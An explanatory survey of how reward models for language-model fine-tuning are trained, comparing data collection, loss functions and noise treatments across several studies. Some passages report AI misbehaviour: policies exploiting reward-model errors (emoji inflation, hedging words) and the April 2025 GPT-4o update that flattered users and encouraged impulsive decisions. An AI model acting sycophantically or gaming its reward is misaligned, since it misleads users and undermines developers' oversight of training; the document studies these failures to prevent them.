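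The team started the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public tasks such as question answering. They chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons, and got similar results from plain GPT-3 and from a model trained on demonstrations. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This mattered because the team also used the reward model's weights to initialise the *value function*, a network that predicts how much reward a response will earn, which their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, needs. They therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to score every policy, including one nearly 30 times its size.

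One training step looks like this:

```
for each of the 64 prompts x in the batch:
    score every labelled response to x once with the reward model
    list every pair (w, l) in which the labeller ranked w above l
    loss[x] = average over these pairs of -log sigmoid(score[w] - score[l])

loss = average of loss[x] over the batch
compute the gradient of loss with respect to all the network's weights
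change the weights by one optimiser step at the current learning rate
```

Tied responses produce no pair. Each prompt has up to nine responses, which form up to 36 pairs, so a batch of 64 prompts can hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Because the loss averages within each prompt, every prompt counts equally, whether its ranking yields six pairs or 36.

The derivative of the prompt's loss with respect to a response's score is the number of wins the model predicts for that response minus the number it had, divided by the number of pairs. If four ranked responses, which form six pairs, start with equal scores, the model predicts 1.5 wins for each. The top response had three wins, so gradient descent raises its score with a weight of 1.5/6, or 0.25. The second had two, so its weight is 0.5/6, or about 0.08.

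When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset instead of keeping pairs from the same ranking together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs, so after shuffling the network could update on the same text eight times in one pass. That makes it easy for the network to memorise the texts instead of learning something that applies to new ones.

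Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch element stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy and loss on validation data. It also takes less computation, because nine responses need nine passes through the network, while scoring the 36 pairs separately would take 72. This is one of the few choices in the recipe whose effect is clear, because the team tried both arrangements.

They trained for one pass over the data, which at 64 prompts per batch is only about 500 updates. The learning rate started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of that. Changing the starting rate by up to 50% made little difference, but further passes quickly made the validation loss worse. Finally, they shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero.

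### Two reward models, with new data for each round

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger effort at Meta. Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between two responses from different variants of the chat model, sampled with different degrees of randomness. They also rated how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used these ratings to add a margin term to the loss, which requires a wider score gap for clearer preferences. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons and added 1.5 million from public datasets. It had used the public data to get its first reward models started, and kept it because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

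Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta gave annotators separate instructions for each and trained a reward model for each. For safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer responses.

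After many trials, the developers trained the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe, presumably because a model trained only on safety comparisons learns little about which of two safe responses is better.

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each did better in their own area. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model agreed with them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the data, so it doesn't show how much Meta gained by having two.

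Meta started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. A reward model that lacks some of the policy's knowledge may be unable to distinguish true statements from invented ones, and may reward the invented ones. Ouyang and colleagues got good results with a reward model far smaller than their largest policy, so the two evidently don't have to match. A mismatch may matter more for obscure facts than for tone or format.

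Meta collected new comparisons every week. As the chat model improved, its responses changed, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of response it has not seen. Before each new round of tuning, Meta therefore collected comparisons between responses from the latest chat models. It produced five successive versions of the chat model this way.

Using only recent data also caused a problem when Meta fine-tuned its chat models. Up to the third version, Meta trained each model on the highest-scoring responses from the version before, and the third became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added top responses from all earlier versions. They say this solved the problem but give no figures.

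### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Ouyang and colleagues paid for most of the labels they used, as did Meta. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million and trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They concentrated on data because open reward models had stopped improving. Of the top 20 on the most widely used benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

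The first stage of cleaning ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model first described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge the pair. Human annotators then checked a subset under a strict protocol. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers used these human-verified pairs, which they call gold data, for validation. They trained on silver data, which language models had labelled.

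In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver data and tested it on the gold data. For every gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the pool of unchecked pairs. For a pair it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which comes to four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. A group of strong language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the researchers combined the labels.

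The second stage needed no more human work. The researchers kept a pair if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage; otherwise, they used language models to decide. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a further filter. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling. But a wrong label goes through this stage unexamined whenever the reward model makes the same mistake.

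Several experiments tested parts of the procedure separately, scoring reward models by average accuracy across benchmarks. On an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the first reward model, which had trained on a small clean set, but adding cleaned pairs kept raising accuracy. About 290,000 cleaned pairs, or 1.8% of that version, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score higher than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

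The researchers also measured how much parts of the first round contributed. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation added 2.3 points to the starting model's score. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points compared with using their unaided labels.

Another test varied the information and tools available to human annotators. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Its score rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when annotators also had the language model's notes, and to 74.2 under the full protocol with search engines and other tools. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the researchers had already found that the choice of set alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators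 is therefore too small to count as evidence, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is large enough.

The researchers also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the discarded pairs and added those pairs back. This improved the reward model at every stage, which suggests that most of the pairs' original labels were wrong.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | *Llama 2* | Liu and colleagues |
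|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 billion | up to 70 billion | 0.6 to 8 billion |
| Starting network | GPT-3 tuned on public tasks | the chat model | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models |
| Data | rankings for 33,000 prompts | 2.9 million pairs available | 26 million pairs |
| Passes over the data | one | one | one in early runs |
| Batch | 64 prompts, up to 2,304 pairs | 512 pairs | 256, then 10,240 in final runs |
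| Learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶, falling to a tenth | 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 70 billion parameters, otherwise 10⁻⁵, falling to a tenth | falling in early runs, constant in final ones |

The recipes differ in almost every row, so comparing the finished reward models can't show which differences mattered. Limiting training to a single pass has better support, because Ouyang and colleagues and Meta both saw overfitting when they trained for longer. Liu and colleagues report that the larger batch size saved about 35% of the computation and left final performance unchanged, but they also changed the learning-rate schedule, so the saving can't be attributed to batch size alone.

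### Retraining in a live product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, and annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, which is not the same as how good they were for the user. After releasing a version, the team sampled its conversations, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models and trained the next version against them.

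The team removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character at 3% of the conversations. They also filtered the pairs by how much the two responses differed in length and emoji count, since a reward model can easily learn to score those features instead of quality.

They trained two kinds of reward model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pointwise model, the ordinary kind, scores each response separately. The pairwise model reads both responses together and returns one number, s(x, y₀, y₁). The logistic function of that number is the probability that y₀ is better. During training, the preferred response appears first or second at random, so the model can't learn to identify it by position.

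Only the pointwise scores guided reinforcement learning. To evaluate a new version of the policy, the team calculated how often each reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's. This setup is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. A policy trained against the pointwise model may have found responses that this model overrates, but the pairwise model may not overrate the same ones. Both models learned from the same annotators, however, so the pairwise model offers little protection against mistakes in the labels.

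The paper also gives figures for the kind of accuracy loss that made Meta renew its data for Llama 2. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 chose the annotators' preferred response in 72.5% of that month's test pairs, but in only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. On pairs from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Retraining with each new batch restored accuracy. Adding the December batch, for example, raised accuracy on that batch's pairs from 61.9% to 74.2%, with little or no loss on older ones.

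The prompts for reinforcement learning also need to be refreshed. Among users who engaged at all in the team's A/B test, a policy trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement than one trained on older prompts.

Another experiment tested whether annotators need to agree. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers trained one reward model only on pairs with a unanimous verdict and another on every pair, using one of the three labels chosen at random. On unanimous test pairs, the two pointwise models were about equally accurate, at 70.9% and 71.0%, up from 66.8% before training. Noisy labels did more damage in the test set than in the training set. When each test pair had a single random label, the noise hid the improvement, and training hardly seemed to help.

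This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that careful annotation matters, possibly because the two experiments dealt with different kinds of error. Errors partly cancel over many pairs when annotators disagree about which reply is more engaging, but more labels of the same kind won't help if annotators without a search engine all believe the same plausible falsehood. Nie and colleagues themselves warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

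They also had trouble because comparisons don't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. To find prompts that the chat model handled badly, they first looked for low average scores. But long conversations got lower scores regardless of the quality of the replies, and role-play and romantic prompts came up four times too often. They switched to prompts where the scores of several responses varied most, since an added constant doesn't affect that variance.

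The twelfth version failed in its A/B test, where engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The number of emojis had also risen sharply. On user conversations, the reward model had preferred its responses to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had usually won 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, it won only 43.7%. The team concluded that the policy had over-optimised the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large difference between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better, but the team had also changed the annotation guidelines and the data, so the threshold is a rule of thumb based on one failure.

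A later experiment showed that the reward model isn't always the cause of such habits. The researchers removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't earn reward. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers attribute this to the policy's tendency to imitate earlier turns of the conversation, and they now clean the prompts as well.

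### Learned scores beside automatic checks and rubrics

Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them alongside automatically checked answers and rubrics. With a rubric, a language model judges the response on each of a list of explicit criteria, and the developers combine the results into one number. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks and make the standard visible, but the reward depends heavily on the judge. Even for mathematics, a correctness check doesn't determine how much to reward style or brevity.

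Developers can also use a reward model that someone else has trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented language model, used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and collected no new labels. It took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but did not use the dataset's preference labels during training. The policy generated its own responses, the reward model scored them, and a penalty that grew linearly with length discouraged padding.

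Every five steps, the developers also checked the reward model's score on prompts from another source, and they released the checkpoint from iteration 29. This check can show whether the policy has merely adapted to its training prompts. If the same reward model gives the scores, as it seems to here, the check can't reveal over-optimisation, because a response that exploits the model's errors gets a high score on new prompts too. A ready-made reward model is also not trained on new comparisons, which Meta found necessary as its policies changed, although the variety in Liu and colleagues' data may partly make up for this.

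### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When developers combine rewards, strengthening one signal weakens the others. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it rolled out over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

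OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o's reinforcement learning used several reward signals, for things such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

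This can happen even if the main reward model hasn't changed. Suppose it scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a model of user ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.5 points. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, and reinforcement learning will make it more likely. The same reversal can occur at fixed weights if the ratings model's scores are more spread out, since learned score gaps have no natural unit.

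Nie and colleagues found several problems with using such ratings as a target. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, so a model trained to predict ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The share of positive ratings varied by type of conversation, so the model could predict ratings by recognising the type without judging the response. The team therefore did not use ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used predicted ratings only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses for fine-tuning.

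OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released it. The A/B test was weak evidence against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the update had started to reward. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

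OpenAI describes the events in detail but is uncertain about their causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and gives the ratings signal as one example of a change that may have contributed. It doesn't report how the signals were weighted or compare the update with a version trained without the ratings. That comparison would be needed to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

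## Experiments that compare loss functions

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings signal. Researchers who study loss functions try to vary only the loss, training several reward models on the same data from the same starting network. Some then measure accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the better response in a pair the higher score. Others use the reward models to select responses or train a policy, then judge the results.

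### A classifier in place of the Bradley-Terry loss

Sun and colleagues ran the largest comparison to test their argument that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. An ordinary classifier can do this too. It ignores the pairing and learns from each response separately, with the label "won" or "lost". If the winner has score s_w and the loser s_l, the classifier's loss for the two is

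L = −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)

Suppose the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's with the same weight, 0.31, because it depends only on the gap between them. The classifier compares each score with zero, so it raises the winner's score with weight 0.23 and lowers the loser's with weight 0.60. Every prompt contributes one win and one loss, so features of the prompt alone can't predict which response won, and training doesn't push the classifier to learn which prompts are easy.

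The researchers used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They varied how they chose the responses, how noisy the labels were, how many comparisons there were, which of three kinds of reward model they trained, and the random seed. This gave 12,960 combinations. The reward models were small and took fixed embeddings of the text as input. The three kinds were a neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees.

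A gold reward model replaced the annotators. It labelled a pair correctly with probability σ(β·d), where d is the difference between the two gold scores and β is the annotator's reliability. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 500 responses and measuring how much the gold score improved, rather than by measuring its accuracy on pairs.

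The classifiers generally selected better responses than the models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. This held with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons, and the classifiers' results worsened less as the labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry loss did better only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, since the agreement rate Ouyang and colleagues measured implies that roughly 16% are wrong.

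This result is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with gold scores multiplied by β. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't come from labels that violate the model's assumptions. Presumably they learned more from a limited number of noisy labels. The main results are in charts, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Developers usually train the whole language model rather than a small network on fixed embeddings, so the classifiers' lead might not carry over.

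### Comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues also tested their proposal to compare responses to different prompts. They trained reward models on pairs of responses drawn at random from the whole dataset, using 40,000 comparisons with β set to 1. These reward models selected substantially better responses than those trained on ordinary pairs, with both losses and on both datasets.

To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold score, and paired either the two middle responses or the best and the worst. When the paired responses had similar scores, reward models trained within prompts often failed to improve on the base model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. Comparing across prompts made little difference when the scores were far apart. Randomly sampled pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the deliberately similar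 pairs, so ordinary preference data may often have this problem.

So the gain seems to come from larger differences in quality, as the paper's theory predicts. But an experiment with a gold reward model can't show whether people would label such pairs reliably. Developers who can't rely on such labels could still look for pairs with larger differences within each prompt.

### The margin term

The plain loss depends only on which response won. The margin term in *Llama 2* makes the loss depend on the strength of the preference too:

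L = −log σ(Δ − m)

Here Δ is the score gap and m is the margin, which is larger for clearer preferences. In an example from Lambert, annotators grade responses from 1 to 5, and a pair with grades 5 and 2 gets a margin of 3. A score gap of 3 then gives the same loss as a gap of zero would without the margin.

Meta found that the margin term made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed, which were already the easiest. The final model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where they rated one "negligibly better" or were unsure. Meta considered accuracy on the clear pairs more important for improving the chat model.

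The margin term also split the scores into two groups, most visibly with large margins. This doesn't affect best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning a policy would gain much more by moving a response from the lower group to the upper one than by improving it within its group.

Adding a margin term also means that the score gap no longer gives the log odds of a preference. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. With a margin of 1 on every rating, whichever response the annotator prefers, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at 3.29, a gap that would mean 96% prefer A under the Bradley-Terry formula.

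Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. To collect clear differences another way, Meta had annotators edit some of the preferred responses to improve them further. Each of these prompts then had three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, preferred and rejected.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin automatically from the reward model's confidence, so that annotators don't have to supply it, and reports better accuracy and downstream results. The paper also warns that the margin shouldn't overly penalise subtle differences in quality. Lambert notes that using the strength of preferences has improved some reward models but has not become standard practice.

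### One pair under three losses

Another way to use preference strength is to multiply the loss by it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced this as the scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −m · log σ(Δ)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with m = 3 has the same effect as three copies of a pair with m = 1.

Suppose annotators rated the first response "much better" in the earlier example, where the scores were 1.2 and 0.4. The plain loss is then 0.37, the loss with a margin of 3 is 2.31, and the scaled loss is 1.11. The table gives the weight each loss puts on widening the gap between the scores, for this pair and two others with the same rating.

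| Score gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 0.8, the margin and scaled losses have almost the same effect, about three times that of the plain loss. They differ once the model has learned the preference. At a gap of 4, the margin loss still widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, five times that of the scaled loss, which may be why Meta's scores split into two groups. When the model strongly contradicts the label, the weight can't exceed 1 under the margin loss but approaches 3 under the scaled loss, so a wrong label marked "much better" can do three times as much damage under the scaled loss.

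If annotators rated the first response only "slightly better", the scaled loss would equal the plain loss, but a margin of 1 would raise the weight from 0.31 to 0.55.

The scaled loss also gives more weight to annotators with stronger preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators find A slightly better and 30% find B much better. With the plain loss, A scores 0.85 higher than B. The scaled loss gives A's supporters a total weight of 0.7 and B's supporters 0.9. It is lowest when A's score minus B's is log(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, so B scores higher. This partly addresses the problem that comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, provided that different annotators mean the same thing by "much better".

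### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare these losses with regression, which trains the reward model to predict each response's rating by minimising the squared error. Earlier comparisons were difficult because ratings and preferences came from different datasets. Converting ratings into preferences did not solve this, since reward models trained on the converted labels did comparatively poorly in the researchers' early tests. Two responses can both deserve a 3 out of 4 for helpfulness even though one is better. When two responses had equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

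The researchers therefore collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped pairs where even these three differed widely, and pairs where the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss and tuned the learning rate separately for each one.

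The scores below are the reward models' average accuracies over the four categories of RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

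The margin term gave no overall gain. Scaling the loss added 1.2 points, which brought the result close to that of regression. Training the regression model further with the scaled loss improved it slightly, perhaps because the ratings and preferences contain partly different information. Further training with the plain loss or the margin loss did not improve it.

These differences are small for a benchmark of this size. With 2,985 independent test pairs, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the table gives only one score for each loss. The differences within individual categories are larger, but they partly cancel in the averages. Among the models trained directly from Llama 3.1, the plain loss scored highest of the three Bradley-Terry losses on reasoning (97.9%, against 96.0% for the scaled loss) and lowest on safety (90.5%, against 93.2% for the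 scaled loss).

Another version of the reward model was trained on the annotators' written reasons to write out a comparison before choosing a response. It scored 88.1, while a version trained to output only the choice scored 90.0. With fewer than 7,000 examples, the explanations seem to have made the task harder.

Regression has a practical advantage because its scores keep the meaning of the annotators' rating scale. They usually fall between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Suppose a model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4, and annotators rated them 4 and 1. Regression would raise both scores, while every Bradley-Terry loss would raise the first and lower the second.

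The study offers little evidence that the choice of loss affects the policy. The researchers compared plain, margin and scaled versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model and prompts, the policy scored 58.6 with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE.

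*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss because of this result. This shows that the loss is useful in practice, but it doesn't test again whether the scaled loss outperforms the plain loss.

### Treatments of noisy labels

Preference strength can make reliable pairs count for more. A different approach is to limit how confident the reward model becomes in any pair. With label smoothing, the loss assumes a small probability ε that the label is wrong:

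L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

The weight on widening the gap becomes 1 − ε − σ(Δ). With ε at 0.1, the weight at a gap of 0.8 is 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the plain loss. It falls to zero at a gap of 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%, and beyond that the loss narrows the gap. This stops the gap for a unanimous pair from growing without limit.

Label smoothing does little to limit the damage from a wrong label, though. At a gap of −4, the weight is still 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the plain loss. Developers can reduce it further by including labelling errors in the probability model. If annotators reverse their label with probability ε, the observed label has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that. The weight at a gap of −4 is then only 0.12, because such a label is probably wrong under this probability model. For the same reason,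 a reward model that is confidently mistaken will learn very slowly from correct labels.

Both methods address errors that occur even on easy pairs, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for frequent errors on close pairs. Sun and colleagues' simulated annotators made only that kind of error, so their results don't show how well either method works. Wang and colleagues didn't test them either.

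When several people have judged the same pair of responses, developers can use the share of votes as a soft label. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reward models trained on preference probabilities in this way. If three of four annotators prefer response A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.1. The soft-label loss equals the average of the plain loss over the four votes, so it keeps information that a majority vote would discard, without changing the underlying model.

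Wang and colleagues instead removed the doubtful pairs. This raised an agreement statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that rise was inevitable, since they removed the judgements that disagreed most. Filtering also can't correct a bias that annotators share. In their data, the response shown second won 41.6% of the time and the one shown first 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

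### A score at every token

A standard reward model learns only from the score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to the loss so that the earlier scores predict the final one. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K the final score, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(Δ) + a · Σ(r_k − r_K)² + b · Σ(r_k − r_(k+1))²

The sums run over the tokens of both responses, and a and b are the weights of the two terms. One term moves each score towards the final score, and the other moves it towards the next token's score. During training, the later score in each difference is a fixed target, so the added terms can't reduce the loss by moving the final score towards the earlier ones.

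Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome. If half the likely continuations of an unfinished response end with a score of 2 and half with −1, the best intermediate score is 0.5. The value function in PPO estimates this same average, which explains the paper's title.

Nikulkov trained seven models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 90% of a public set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The added terms barely changed accuracy on complete responses. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 93.5% with the plain loss and 93.6% with the added terms. But when that model was given only the first half of each response, the added terms raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%. The gain on half responses varied widely between models. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter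 Qwen model.

Such high accuracy on half a response also suggests that the preferred and rejected responses in this dataset differ early on, perhaps in style. The difference might appear later in other kinds of data, such as mathematical solutions, where a decisive mistake can come in the second half.

Scoring every token can help locate errors. One test response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the list continued correctly, while the ordinary model's scores fluctuated throughout. However, token scores do not replace labels for each step. On a benchmark for finding the first error in mathematical reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter version of the new model trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9, while a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored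 78.3.

In reinforcement learning, Nikulkov used one network as both reward model and value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The resulting policy was about as good as one trained with separate networks.

### Discretised rewards

A continuous score almost always ranks one response above another, even when both are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. In one test, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, an open reward model, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah at −19.3, though both answers are correct. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer famous names, although fame is irrelevant to the question.

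To address this, the researchers process the scores of a finished reward model instead of changing its loss. They score each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, and use the spread to estimate the score's uncertainty. They then group responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, and replace each score with its group's rank. With a distance of 10 points for Skywork V1, small differences among the top names would disappear. But Farah and Sock would probably share a group, so a correct answer would still get no more reward than a wrong one.

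The researchers tested four reward models on prompts with several equally good answers. They counted how often a good answer clearly outscored a bad one, and how often two equally good answers got nearly the same score. For Skywork V1, grouping lowered the rate of clear wins from 99.2% to 97.4% and raised the rate of near-ties from 42.4% to 52.5%. For GRM, clear wins fell from 97.0% to 82.6% and near-ties rose from 41.4% to 78.5%. Averaging the four scores without grouping them brought no such improvement.

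In one of their experiments training policies, 80% of the preference pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". With the raw scores, the policy eventually filled its answers with "possibly" and followed instructions less well. With grouped scores, it hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

In a broader test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each of the four reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, then measured performance on three benchmarks. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and never worsened it by that much. A difference of one standard deviation over three runs is weak evidence in any single comparison, but ten improvements and no declines of that size would be unlikely if grouping had no effect.

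The count leaves out one failure. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run collapsed, but the runs varied too much for this to count as a decline. Some improvements also only made the policy's decline during training smaller. With GRM and the weaker penalty, the policy scored 47.2% on MATH before training, 39.5% after training with raw scores, and 45.9% after training with grouped ones. Grouping also made training about 15% slower.

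Viswanathan and colleagues mention concurrent work that trains reward models to output ordered categories directly, using preference strengths as labels. That work is meant to improve accuracy and doesn't measure oversensitivity separately.

### Changing the pairs and keeping the loss

The same loss can also produce different rewards if developers choose the pairs differently. Developers commonly generate N responses, have an annotator pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one of the others. When N is 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such pairs.

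The answer is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh random sample. Let u be the share of the model's responses that are worse than a given response. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1) at u, as in best-of-n sampling, and a random response has density 1. The loss is lowest when the score is the logarithm of the ratio of these densities:

r = (N − 1) · log u + constant

The score therefore ranks the responses correctly, but its size depends on N and on the other responses, not on how much better one response is than another. The gap in score between a response that beats 90% of the others and one that beats half is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. In practice the rejected response comes from the same group as the winner, so the formula is only approximate, but the approximation improves as N grows.

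Larger gaps are easier to learn because a small error in the scores is less likely to reverse the order. But with a large N, nearly every pair contains one of the best responses, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between mediocre ones. The best N should therefore be large when there are few pairs and small when there are many. This happened in simulations with a known reward. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

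On real prompts, with responses from Llama 3.1 and labels from an existing reward model, larger N improved accuracy when pairs were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. With more data, smaller N reached the same accuracy as larger N but did not exceed it.

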